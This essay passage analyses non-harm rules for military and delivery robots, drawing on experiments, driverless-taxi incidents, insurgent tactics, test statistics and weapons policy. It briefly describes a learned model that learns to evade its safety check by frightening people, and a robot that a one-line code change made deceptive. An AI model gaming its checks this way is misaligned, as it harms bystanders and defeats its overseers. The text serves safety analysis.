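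### When doing nothing also counts as harm

A robot can satisfy all these limits by standing still. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov ruled this out in his First Law of Robotics, which also says that a robot may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The clause appeals to people who think a machine that stands by while a person dies has done something wrong. It would require robots to do much more than the non-harm rule does.

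Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, used small wheeled robots to test something close to Asimov's clause. One robot had to reach a goal without driving into a virtual hole 60 centimetres wide. A second robot, standing in for a human, could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it.

Every half second, the first robot's software simulated about 30 possible actions and predicted how each would affect both robots. It was designed to give each outcome a danger score, such as 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the human was equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot looked after itself. Otherwise it chose the action least dangerous for the human, even if that meant risking a collision.

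With one human in danger, this worked every time. The robot left its route and drove in front of a second robot standing in for the human, and the second robot's collision avoidance then turned it away from the hole.

The team then added a second stand-in for a human, so that two were heading for the hole at once. In 33 runs, the robot saved both three times, one 16 times and neither 14 times. Winfield watched the videos and concluded that there had clearly been time to save one. In his blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), he explains that the robot sometimes set off towards one stand-in, detected the danger to the other and changed direction, which left it too late to save either.

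The researchers had given the robot no rule for choosing between the two, because they thought ethicists should write one. The successful runs were partly luck. Small differences in starting positions and times meant the robot sometimes detected one danger first and got there before it could switch.

Robots in Asimov's early stories fail in similar ways. According to Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016), the stories treat the laws as forces of varying strength, which can leave a robot stuck in an unintended balance between them. Penalties work the same way. Winfield's robots also chose their actions with a weighted sum, but the main cause of their failures seems to have been that they constantly recalculated and nothing made them keep to an earlier choice.

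The experiment does not show that a duty to rescue is unworkable. Engineers could tell the robot to continue with the first rescue unless the second became clearly more urgent, which would probably have prevented many of the 14 failures. For wounded soldiers, the order could follow the First Geneva Convention, under which only urgent medical reasons can decide who is treated first. But a robot required to rescue everyone may be unable to do so, whereas it can usually avoid injuring people by stopping.

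Later work solved only part of the problem. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018), humanoid robots faced the same choice, and in three of five runs the rescuer again changed direction after setting off. Winfield blamed this partly on the software, which reconsidered its decision about once a second. The humanoids could also call out "danger!" to someone heading toward a hazard. If the person replied that they understood, the robot treated them as responsible for themselves and did not intervene.

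In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues moved the ethical decisions into a separate layer of software. They noted that a layer that can only veto actions cannot prevent harm through inaction, because the right action may never come up for approval. If every ordinary option leaves a human too close to danger, their layer proposes three points where the robot could block that person's path.

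Their software compares the options in a fixed order, starting with the danger to the human. If two options both meet the threshold for safety, it treats them as equally safe and moves on to the next test. These thresholds keep small changes in the sensor readings from affecting the decision too much, which could also reduce the switching that Winfield saw. But their experiments had only one stand-in for a human, so they did not test whether the robot could choose between two.

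The clause also causes difficulty when one person is attacking another. Suppose a gunman is about to kill a shopkeeper, and an armed robot can stop him only by killing him. If each death scores 10, shooting and holding fire are equally bad for the humans as a group. Under Dennis and colleagues' order of priority, the software would then compare the danger to the robot under each choice. If the gunman was also shooting at the robot, it would kill him to protect itself. If two shopkeepers were in danger, it would kill him because their deaths would score 20 and his would score 10. The rule started as a ban on harming people, but it would now allow the robot to kill whenever the scores favoured doing so.

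A robot that can predict harm well enough to prevent it also has the information it would need to cause harm. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, built a robot that helped a stand-in for a human choose the correct one of two buttons. By changing a single line of code, they made the robot compete for the reward instead. Another change to the same line made it point to the wrong button, so the stand-in lost and the robot gained nothing.

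They concluded that the risk of tampering raised serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into robots whose failures can kill. Their argument applies most directly to robots that search for the best outcome for people. A governor that can only block actions is safer in this respect, because someone who corrupts it cannot make it propose an attack. That person could still switch it off, so it needs protection too.

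### When a learned model steers

In all these designs, people wrote the rules that determine the robot's actions. When a robot drives with a learned model, its actions depend on millions of numbers set in training, and no engineer can identify the one that keeps it from hitting people. Engineers can build the limit into the training, include it in the model's written instructions, or add a separate check between the model and the motors.

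Training with a fixed penalty can miss the intended limit, so Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that target the limit directly. In the simplest one, the penalty rises during training while the model breaks the limit and falls when the model has room to spare. They tested this on a task that required a model to give one answer an average probability of at least 70 percent. None of the fixed penalties they tried hit the target, but the adjustable one did across a wide range of settings.

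Experiments with image-processing models support this. In *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026), a model that had to satisfy a limit on each image produced fewer large violations than one with a fixed penalty. It also did not sacrifice accuracy by improving images far beyond what the limit required. Large violations matter most for a robot because they may cause a broken leg rather than a bruise.

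Training can reduce violations without eliminating them. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data, and a crowd in an unfamiliar town is new data. Tests of robot constitutions showed a similar weakness in written instructions.

A separate check calculates the protective distance and cuts the speed if somebody is too close, whatever the model has learned or proposes. Bremner and colleagues point out that engineers can examine such a layer independently of the rest of the robot. This is especially useful with learned models, because an army may want to replace the model every few months. The army would still have to confirm that the braking distance and other figures in the check were right for the robot, but it would not have to rebuild the rule.

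The check works only if it can detect people the model has missed. If the check and the model use the same camera and the same software to find people, they will miss the same people. A laser scanner would be a better basis for the check because it measures the distance to any object without trying to recognise it. For the same reason, the robot would also stop for sacks and bushes.

Engineers who use a learned model to detect people need to know its longest processing time as well as its error rate. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that safety standards require protective distances to allow for that time. Suppose the detector in the worked example usually takes 0.1 seconds but occasionally takes 0.5. During the extra 0.4 seconds, the person and the robot move another 1.04 metres closer, so the protective distance rises from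 0.89 to 1.93 metres. A faster but slightly less accurate detector could let the robot work closer to people.

Training can also undermine the check. A model rewarded only for quick deliveries may learn to get past the check, for example by driving in a way that frightens people into jumping aside. The check would record that the robot kept its distance, even if someone fell into a ditch. Engineers therefore have a reason to build the limit into the training as well, and to count anyone who falls while avoiding the robot as injured by it.

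Engineers can restrict the gun more simply than with any calculation, by connecting the trigger only to the operator's control unit. The model then cannot fire, however badly it misunderstands the crowd. Because it still drives the robot, it could still run someone over.

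## Answering abuse without force, and people who exploit restraint

A robot that may not hurt a boy with a stone can still drive away, warn him, shut itself down, film him, call a soldier or try to get people nearby to stop him. Researchers have tried most of these responses in shopping malls, laboratories and universities, mainly on children and students. Hardly anyone there wanted to destroy the robot, and nobody had a gun, so the experiments are very weak evidence about insurgents. They can still help a commander deal with bored or curious people at a checkpoint.

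### Leaving, warning and shutting down

The best-known experiment on leaving as a response to abuse took place in a Japanese shopping mall, where children kept blocking a robot's path, insulted it and sometimes kicked or punched it. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) combined a statistical model of when abuse happened with a simulator of how pedestrians move. The robot used these to predict abuse and leave before it started, generally by heading for taller people, who were likely to be adults. Abuse became less frequent when the robot did this.

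Moving towards adults helps if they will restrain the children, but at a checkpoint the nearest adults may have sent them. A supply robot could still use the method to choose a quieter street, but a robot that guards a gate leaves it less protected by moving away. Insurgents who notice that stones drive the robot off will throw them whenever they want it gone.

Spoken warnings have a poor record. In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) set out to study whether people distrust generous offers. They put a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, on a table at a New Zealand university. It offered passers-by a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it, while a researcher a few metres away secretly controlled it. Twenty-one people stole cookies, but nobody took the money. Nine people touched the robot uninvited, and eight of them pressed its power button repeatedly.

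The robot told them "Do not touch me" or "Do not take a cookie without my permission". Two people left quickly, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the researchers had to tell them to stop. Nobody abused the young man who made the same offers in other sessions. These were side observations. Lebrun and colleagues did not compare the warning with silence, so they could not tell whether the warning made the abuse worse.

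Empty warnings also make it harder to identify attackers at a checkpoint. In the earlier example of the camera system, a person who ignored a shouted warning had a 59 percent chance of being an attacker, because 95 percent of the harmless people stopped. If people hear the robot shout all day and nothing ever follows, perhaps only half of the harmless ones will stop. About 50 of them would then walk on, along with the 7 attackers, and the chance that a person who ignored the warning was an attacker would fall to 13 percent. A commander therefore has a reason to save warnings for people he needs to stop, and to have a soldier follow them up.

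Stopping play discouraged abuse better than talking did. *Designing Shelly* (Ku, Choi and colleagues, 2018) proposed a tortoise-shaped robot that suspends all interaction when a child hits, kicks or lifts it. Shelly pulls its head and limbs into its shell and turns off its lights. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn That Robot Abuse Is a Bad Thing*, hiding for 14 seconds significantly reduced abuse compared with not hiding. Hiding for 7 seconds increased abuse because the children treated it as a reward. When the robot hid for 28 seconds, they got bored and left.

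Shelly's designers counted the 28-second version as a failure because they wanted children to keep playing, but a checkpoint commander would be glad to see them stop. Shutting down doesn't help, though, against people who want the robot switched off. If a guard robot stops filming whenever somebody hits it, an insurgent can stop the filming by hitting it. When hit, the robot should stop doing whatever amuses people, such as turning its head or answering back, and keep its cameras running.

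Shelly also depended on the other children, because those who wanted to keep playing complained about the one who had hit it. An officer could try something similar by closing the gate for an hour after each stone, so that people in the queue turn on the boys. Closing the gate while stones are flying is a safety measure, but keeping it closed afterwards to pressure the queue punishes people for something they did not do. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids collective penalties, as does Additional Protocol II in the civil wars it covers.

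Some people resent even a polite withdrawal. Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025), in *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, describe a talking robot that spent three days in a British church. They had programmed it to end a conversation if visitors repeatedly strayed from the subject of the church. When it did this to one group, a visitor called it "a whore", but the robot was not damaged, which would be a good result at a checkpoint.

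A more recent design allows for annoyance that builds up gradually. Yonezawa, Yamazoe and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Prototyping of Avoidance Behaviors Triggered by a User's Physical Approach*, programmed a robot arm to react when someone comes too close. Ten times a second, the software turns the person's distance into a score *n* and adds it to a fading total:

*sₜ = nₜ + c × sₜ₋₁*,

where *c* is the share of the old total that it keeps. If the total passes a threshold, the arm draws back, pushes the person away or makes a striking motion, depending on its settings.

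In one example, *c* is 0.7 and a friend's hand stays 30 centimetres away. Each reading adds 0.25, and the total passes the threshold of 0.75 after 0.7 seconds. For an acquaintance at the same distance, each reading adds 0.56, but the threshold is 2.0. The total levels off at about 1.85, so the arm never draws back, however long the hand stays there.

At a checkpoint, people could exploit that second case by working out the right distance and standing there all day. An army could still use a running total to decide when to call the operator, as long as steady harassment eventually pushed the total over the threshold. Only the version that draws back is clearly compatible with a non-harm rule. Yonezawa and colleagues accept that a harmful blow would be wrong. They did not test how people react to the arm.

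### Whether bystanders help

Other people may restrain an abuser so that the robot does not have to. Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) tested this with 48 people in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*. Each did a memory task beside a toy robot called Cozmo and a young man secretly working for the researchers. He insulted the robot after his own wrong answers, and later lifted it, pushed its head down, shook it and knocked it over. For a third of the participants the robot ignored him, for another third it shut down for 15 seconds, and for the rest it acted sad and later angry.

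Forty-five of the 48 participants set the robot upright, 38 of them while the man was still in the room. Twenty-seven said something to discourage him, such as asking why he was angry, but none told him outright to stop.

The robot's reaction affected how people felt about the abuse more than whether they helped. They rated the verbal abuse as worse when the robot shut down (6.63 out of 7) than when it acted emotionally (5.13) or did nothing (5.06). The share who helped did not differ significantly, although nearly everyone set the robot upright, which left little room for a difference. Tan and colleagues suggest that an angry robot may look able to defend itself. Some people who held back said it was not their place to tell a stranger how to treat an object. Many who helped just wanted the robot to work, and one said they could not afford to repair it.

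A follow-up at Yale used three Cozmos. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?*, participants stepped in more often when the other two robots turned towards the abused robot and looked sad than when they did nothing. Marynel Vázquez, who worked on both experiments, recommends that a robot in public express sadness and shut down for a few seconds.

A pilot for that experiment is more relevant to a checkpoint. The researchers programmed the robot to knock down, apparently by mistake, something the participant had helped build. One participant then mildly mistreated the robot too. Vázquez concluded that past some threshold, people are unlikely to help a robot and may even become its adversaries. Many people in the crowd at the gate will have passed that threshold before they see the robot, because soldiers raided a house the night before.

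Strangers help robots that have not harmed them. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot that signalled when it was uncertain, passers-by helped it 29 times in 15.5 hours, or about once every half hour. But this kind of help does not require confronting an angry person, as defending a robot from abuse might.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, reported how angry people felt in what was apparently the same video experiment that Yang and colleagues described in 2026. Anger averaged 3.04 for the spider-like robot, 4.19 for the two-footed one and 4.12 for the humanoid. The robots' shapes may not explain the whole gap, because the spider's legs were broken one by one while the others were kicked or shoved. The experiment also measured only feelings, and people can get angry at a video without having the courage to act.

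If a shopkeeper stops a crowd from burning a foreign army's robot at a checkpoint, insurgents may kill him as a collaborator. A robot that pleads for his help puts him in danger to save a machine. A non-harm rule would not forbid the plea, because the insurgents, not the robot, would do the killing. But an army that adopts the rule to protect people like him should not program its robots to ask for help. Its officers can talk to parents and elders in private instead.

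Calling a soldier puts that soldier at risk, though it is safer for everyone else. An operator who speaks through the robot's loudspeaker in his own voice might get some of the respect that the New Zealand students showed the man with the cookies, although that man was there in person.

### When people know the robot will stop

A robot that always stops for people gives them a reason to stand in front of it. Engineers call it the "freezing robot problem" when a cautious robot makes little or no progress because it keeps giving way. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) treats the problem as a version of chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) gives the usual payoffs, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. The table lists the robot's payoff first.

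| | Person gives way | Person keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot gives way** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Robot keeps going** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both sides have to worry about a crash as long as either might keep going. A non-harm rule removes the robot's option to keep going, which is the bottom row of the table. The person then gets 3 for giving way and 4 for keeping going, so he keeps going every time. The robot cannot avoid the game, because refusing to play amounts to giving way. A player wins at chicken by convincing the other that he will not swerve, but an army that publishes a non-harm rule has convinced everyone that its robots will.

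The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he points out that pedestrians know such a car will not be drunk or distracted and will obey the law, so they can "cross with impunity" if it has enough room to brake. According to UC Santa Cruz's account of his study, this disadvantage slows self-driving cars in city traffic and may discourage people from adopting them. Millard-Ball also thinks neighbourhoods may become better places to walk.

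Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled an encounter in which a car and a pedestrian separately decide, at each step, whether to give way. Both become more likely to give way as they get closer. But if their positions are the only signals they give each other, the best strategy for each always includes some chance of keeping going, and therefore some chance of a collision. That chance may be tiny, but without it the car poses no credible threat. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* describes a proof of concept, the first attempt to fit this model in real time to people facing a physical vehicle.

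Later work on the model suggests that a vehicle could also make progress by threatening something milder than a collision. Suppose a person gains *b* by stepping in front of the robot, but with probability *q* he suffers a penalty *L* instead. Stepping out pays as long as

*(1 − q) × b > q × L*, or *q < b / (b + L)*.

A 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury is enough to deter someone if the injury is 10,000 times as bad as the gain is good. If the penalty is a soaking that is only four times as bad as the gain is good, the robot has to soak more than one person in five to deter people.

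The first figure happens to equal the looser risk limit in the earlier examples, but that limit applied only to accidents. A non-harm rule forbids a deliberate collision however rare it is, so it rules out the threat that makes the car credible in Fox and colleagues' model.

Milder penalties are harder to classify. A robot might spray water, sound a horn too quiet to damage hearing, or drive unpleasantly close. Water that is harmless to a healthy adult in warm weather could perhaps harm an old man in the cold. A horn could start a stampede in a packed street. Driving close reduces the distance that keeps people safe. A short blast of the horn on an open road is the easiest to reconcile with a non-harm rule, and people will probably get used to it.

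The formula works equally well when the penalty is a fine or an arrest the next day instead of something the robot does. If a stolen battery is worth $500 to a thief and an arrest would cost him the equivalent of $5,000, stealing stops paying once he thinks the chance of arrest is above about 9 percent. The robot can help raise that chance by filming him.

None of these penalties deters someone who wants to suffer them. An insurgent may send a child into the road hoping to film a foreign robot hurting her. If the robot's designers gave it a small chance of not stopping, he would only need to try more often. Reliable restraint is the best policy against him because it gives him nothing to film.

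Ordinary pedestrians exploit robots less than Millard-Ball's theory predicts. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers walked beside delivery robots in crowded streets and found that people consistently gave way, while the robots rarely moved to avoid anyone. Some people opened the food compartments of parked robots, but most left them alone. This does not refute the theory, because pedestrians save time by cutting in front of a car but gain nothing by blocking a delivery robot. People who hate the army that sent a robot do have a reason to block it, since they see obstructing the army as a gain in itself.

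### What crowds have done to driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the closest civilian equivalent, because they stop for people and sometimes attract anger about much more than traffic. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised them by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This hurt nobody and took no technical skill, but each car stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone.

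Other crowds have been more destructive. On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, people smashed the windows of an empty taxi belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google. Someone threw a firework inside, and the car burned out. On 8 June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people vandalised Waymo taxis and set at least five on fire. Waymo withdrew its cars from the area, and the police warned that burning lithium-ion batteries give off toxic gases.

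Waymo was then providing about 250,000 paid rides a week across all its cities, so five burned cars come to one for every 50,000 rides that week. That average understates the danger in the few blocks where the cars were burned that day. A checkpoint near a house that soldiers have just raided is more like those blocks than like an ordinary taxi route.

Withdrawing worked for Waymo because a taxi company can stop serving a district for a while. An army can also withdraw its supply robots if it accepts late deliveries, but it can't leave a gate unguarded. The fires also show that an undefended robot can endanger the people around it. An army that wants to protect those people should choose batteries that are hard to ignite, even if they weigh more.

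Restraint is more troubling when a robot is carrying a passenger. In September 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo taxi and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. The car would not drive at them, so she was stuck until they gave up. Remote staff can talk to a passenger and call the police, but they cannot make anyone move. A human driver might have edged forward and relied on the men to step aside, but a non-harm rule forbids that threat. A wounded soldier on a boxed-in rescue robot would be in a similar position, with more dangerous people outside and help much further away.

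Police and courts can still punish an attacker later. In 2024, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with slashing the tyres of 17 Waymo taxis. Footage from a taxi's cameras can be strong evidence against one man in a quiet street, but it is much less useful against people with covered faces in a crowd of hundreds. Those people are also the most likely to burn the car.

### How insurgents could adapt

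A traffic cone could defeat a driverless taxi because people can change their behaviour faster than engineers can change a machine. The law professor Kenneth Anderson made this point about war in a 2008 post on the blog Opinio Juris, *Battlefield Robots as a Technological Response to 'Lawfare'*. He argued that the United States no longer answers violations of the law of war with reprisals, and partly for that reason looks to technology for protection against enemies who hide among civilians. Those enemies study the law to predict what a law-abiding army will do. When a new robot defeats one unlawful tactic, they can usually find another before engineers can respond.

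Anderson presents this as a general tendency and gives no examples, but he is probably right about the machines. Changing a robot's design may take months of work and testing, while boys can invent a new way to annoy it in an afternoon. Soldiers can change a route, a timetable or an order just as quickly, so it makes sense to respond to a new trick first by using the robots differently, and to leave their basic rules alone.

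Adapting can also hurt the insurgents. In Iraq, attacks fell after insurgents killed civilians, perhaps because people gave the coalition more information. A group that puts local children in front of a robot risks a similar reaction from their parents.

#### Children as shields

Suppose insurgents send six children to stand around a robot while a van full of weapons drives past. If the robot may shoot fighters but not civilians, the insurgents have a reason to use the children to shield the driver. Under a full non-harm rule, they don't need to shield him from the robot, because it would not shoot him anyway. They may still want to shield him from soldiers behind a barrier, and they can still use children to stop the robot from moving.

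The best counter is to stop the van with a steel barrier instead of relying on the robot, because a barrier works whether or not there are children nearby. The robot can film the van and its driver. The barrier does little against fighters on foot, some of whom will get through, and it slows every ambulance and delivery. Someone may also have to come forward to lead the children away, within range of anyone waiting to attack.

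#### Theft

An army can discourage theft by making a stolen robot less useful. A battery can be designed to work only in its own robot, a cargo box can lock itself when the robot leaves its route, and the radio can erase its codes. These measures sometimes fail, and an outpost receives a locked box it cannot open. A non-harm rule also forbids measures that injure the thief, such as an exploding box, and the law restricts booby-traps in any case. Food, water and medicine should stay usable, because the people who take them may need them and spoiling them would not get them back.

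Dividing a shipment among cheap, expendable robots makes a large loss less likely. If a robot has a 10 percent chance of being stolen on each trip, one large robot carrying 1,000 kilograms loses everything one time in ten. Ten small robots carrying 100 kilograms each deliver the same 900 kilograms on average, but they have a 99 percent chance of delivering at least 700, assuming the thefts are independent. A crowd that has learned how to stop one small robot can probably stop the next nine, so they should not all take the same road on the same morning. Ten robots may also need ten operators.

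#### Boxing a robot in

People can trap a robot without touching it, by parking cars around it or standing inside the distance it must keep from people. The operator can best avoid this by turning back as soon as a crowd starts to form, though this will mean abandoning some trips unnecessarily. Once trapped, the robot can brake, lock any gun, keep filming and wait. Most crowds eventually leave, but cargo such as blood for a field hospital may spoil before they do.

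When a robot is trapped, the greatest danger is to the soldiers who come to fetch it, because insurgents can use it as bait for an ambush, just as the soldier who operated SWORDS wanted to use his robot as bait for gunmen. Commanders should decide in advance which robots are worth a rescue. They should nearly always leave a cheap robot carrying no patient or weapon until the street is empty, then have it checked for explosives before anyone goes near it.

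Escorts would prevent many of these problems, but they would put soldiers back on the road. Suppose an army loses five robots worth $20,000 each in 100 unescorted trips, and sending four soldiers on every trip would reduce the loss to one robot. The escorts would save $80,000, but soldiers would make 400 journeys between them. If each soldier's journey carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the army saves $2 million in robots for every soldier it expects to lose. American government agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so on these figures the robots should travel alone. The calculation changes when a robot is carrying a casualty, because the escort is then protecting a life as well.

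Other tricks call for similar trade-offs:

| Trick | Counter that harms no one | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the cameras with paint or a cloth | Put spare cameras elsewhere on the robot, and let a fixed camera at the gate watch it | More parts, and more footage for someone to check |
| Lying down beside the robot and claiming that it caused an injury | Call a medic every time, and keep recordings from more than one angle | Medics waste time on false injuries and may be walking into an ambush |
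| Blocking the same supply run every day | Vary the route and the hour, or agree a delivery time with local elders | Longer trips, or a timetable that insurgents can learn too |
| Moving signs or obstacles to steer the robot into an alley | Have it stop and call the operator when the road differs from its map | Frequent stops in a town where people move things all the time |

#### Arrest afterwards

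An army that forbids its robots to use force deters abuse mainly by arresting the abusers later. The authorities can then confront a suspect at a time and place they choose, away from an angry crowd, and a court can hear his side. If he resists, the arrest involves force, but people apply it and can stop when he gives up.

Responding with force can do more harm than the original damage. A second house raid, to arrest a boy for breaking a camera, could bring a larger crowd to the checkpoint the next day. Local police would probably achieve more by visiting his father in daylight and asking him to pay for the camera. Soldiers can then reserve arrests for people who steal weapons or organise attacks.

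Arrests depend on recordings, but recordings may frighten away people the army wants to see. A man who knows where a bomb is buried may not walk up to a gate where a robot films every face, particularly if he thinks someone in the police is helping the insurgents. The army could delete footage after a few days unless somebody has reported an incident, and tell people so. It would then lose some evidence against attackers who watch the gate for weeks before they act.

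## Testing the rule and checking it in service

An army must check that its robots follow the rules it gives them, first on a test ground and then in service. Some rules need little testing. If the trigger connects only to the operator's control unit, an engineer can confirm by inspecting the wiring that the driving software cannot fire the weapon. A limit on accidental injuries is harder to confirm, because showing that a robot rarely hurts anyone takes a great many trials.

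### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a robot breaks its rule with probability *p* in each encounter. Its chance of getting through *N* independent trials without a violation is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Testers who have seen no violations can work out the highest rate still compatible with that record, at 95 percent confidence, by finding the *p* for which this chance is 5 percent:

*(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05*, which gives *p ≈ 3 / N*.

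The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the robot might still break its rule once in 100 encounters. A limit of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean trials. At ten minutes each, these would take 5,000 hours, or about three months of working days for ten robots. Protecting the shopkeeper who passes the gate twice a day would require a limit of 1 in 6 million, which needs 18 million clean trials. A single robot running day and night would take more than 340 years to complete them.

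A good robot can easily fail this test. One that breaks the rule once in 20,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a violation. A robot needs a true rate of about 1 in 285,000 to pass nine times out of ten. Testers can allow for one violation by planning about 47,000 trials, or for two by planning 63,000, but they have to fix the plan before testing starts. A team that keeps testing until the results look good is more likely to pass a bad robot. If engineers change the software after a violation, the earlier trials are evidence only about the old version.

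The trials also have to be independent. If testers stage 300 scenes and repeat each one 100 times, a robot that reacts identically each time has in effect passed 300 trials, which supports a limit of only 1 in 100.

Testers can't run 30,000 trials that might break a volunteer's leg, so they have to use dummies with force sensors and count every contact above the limit. Simulation can supply most of the data, while testers use the real robot to check that it stops where the simulator predicts. A simulator that leaves out mud will underestimate the braking distance in every run, so more runs will not reveal the mistake.

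A robot that is allowed to defend people needs a separate test of how often it fails to do so, because if tests measured only the harm robots cause, one with a broken gun would be rated the safest.

### Why role-players are too kind

Armies already hire role-players to act as villagers and insurgents in training exercises, and could use them to test robots. But role-players have less motive to make a robot fail than a hostile population does, because they are paid either way and soldiers have not raided their homes. Safety officers will not let them throw petrol bombs, and they usually follow a script, so they mostly try tricks that its writer has already thought of. They also have only a few days to study the robot, while people in a town have months.

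The 3/*N* calculation assumes that encounters in service resemble the trials. Suppose one in 10,000 ways of approaching the robot always defeats it, such as hanging a wet blanket over the scanner from a particular side. Role-players who try things at random will see the robot fail about once in 10,000 trials, so it will seem to be just at the limit. But if a boy at the gate discovers the trick and shows his friends, they can use it every afternoon, and the robot will fail every time. San Francisco's activists did much the same with traffic cones.

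Some opponents will want the robot to hurt someone. In a letter about American policy on autonomous weapons, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to trigger an incident, because the United States could lose access to bases or airspace after a bad one.

Testers could run better trials by paying people for each new way they find to make the robot break its rule. They could let these people read the rule, watch the robot for weeks and try again after every repair. Testers could then roughly estimate the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new trick, using a method from wartime codebreaking that the mathematician I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing. The chance is about the number of tricks seen exactly once divided by the total number of attempts. If 2,000 attempts include 40 tricks that appeared only once, the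 chance is about 2 percent. This estimate holds only if people in the town try the same kinds of things as the people paid to test the robot.

Such trials take staff and time. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, Hegseth ordered the office overseeing the Pentagon's operational tests cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 in May 2025 and ended its contractor support within a week. Staffing later partly recovered. A robot that faces people who learn needs repeated rounds of testing and continuing feedback from users. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the department's weapons-testing policies left out both, as ExecutiveGov reported.

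### What to count in service

Once the robots are in use, injury counts alone are not enough to judge them, because a robot that is never used injures nobody. Suppose that over six months robots reduce civilian injuries at a gate from three to one, but soldiers have to walk forward 400 times, instead of 250, to search people or free a stuck machine. A report that listed only injuries would show the improvement but leave out the 150 extra times soldiers had to walk forward.

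Injuries are also too rare to give an early warning. A fleet at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would injure two people on average in 20,000 encounters, but about 5 percent of the time it would injure five or more by chance. A commander could therefore see four people hurt and still not be able to show that the robots had exceeded their limit. Near misses are more frequent, so the commander should also count every time a robot keeps moving when someone is inside the protective distance.

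| What to measure | How to count it | Sign that the rule is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful force | Injuries, threats and near misses per 1,000 encounters | Operators report danger to a person when the recordings show danger only to the robot |
| People left undefended | Cases in which an attacker hurt somebody whom the robot could have protected | Soldiers stop relying on the robot or fix their own weapons to it |
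| Machines lost | Robots wrecked, stolen or waiting for repair, and the soldiers sent to recover them | The unit has no spares, and soldiers stand in front of the barrier again |
| Missions abandoned | Trips cut short, by road and time of day | Failures rise on one road and not on others, because a crowd there has learned how to stop the robot |
| Complaints | Reports to soldiers, local police, elders and an anonymous telephone line | Recordings show the robot bumping into people, but nobody complains |
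| Attacks afterwards | Attacks and useful tips nearby, compared with similar areas that have no robots | Attacks rise or tips dry up where the robots arrive |

Each measure can mislead if used alone. If superiors judge a commander on abandoned missions, he has a reason to push through crowds. If they judge him on lost machines, he may send soldiers to guard them. Few complaints may mean that people are content or that they fear the soldiers who record complaints.

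Bypassing the rule is the easiest failure to hide, but auditors do not need to watch every recording to catch operators who falsely claim they feared for someone's life. If one claim in ten is false, a random sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one false claim. Auditors should also inspect the robots for modifications, since soldiers in Iraq strapped mines to the MARCBOT without asking its designers.

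Cases where people were left undefended require more judgement, because reviewers have to decide whether the robot could have helped. The unit that was there has an interest in the answer, so officers from another unit should review the recordings. Their review should include cases where nobody fired because everybody assumed the robot would.

A commander can learn very little about his own gate from later attacks. The increase in attacks that followed civilian casualties in Afghanistan was far too small to notice in one place. An army would have to combine several months of results from many gates to detect a change that small.

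### What the existing reviews require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s. States need not publish the results of these reviews.

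Such a review could catch a badly chosen setting. If a robot's software fired at anyone who damaged the robot, the reviewers should reject it, because a boy who breaks a camera usually keeps his protection as a civilian. They would not have that reason to reject a robot that fired only at people helping insurgents to wreck it, since those people can be lawful targets. An unarmed supply robot may not be reviewed at all, because it isn't a weapon.

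The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the directive does not require a person to approve each shot, contrary to a common belief.

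The 2023 version exempts some weapons from this senior review. One exemption covers weapons that operate under human supervision and defend uncrewed vehicles by choosing and attacking "materiel targets", meaning objects, not people. It could cover a robot that shot down attack drones to save itself, but not one that decided on its own to shoot the man at the antenna. The directive does not forbid senior officials to approve the second robot, however. A gun that fires only at targets its operator has chosen does not need the senior review.

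The directive is also meant to reduce "unintended engagements". According to the Federation of American Scientists' description of the 2012 version, these are uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not intend to target. The term does not cover an operator who deliberately shoots a boy over a broken camera, though that is probably a crime, or a robot that lets a gunman kill its patient.

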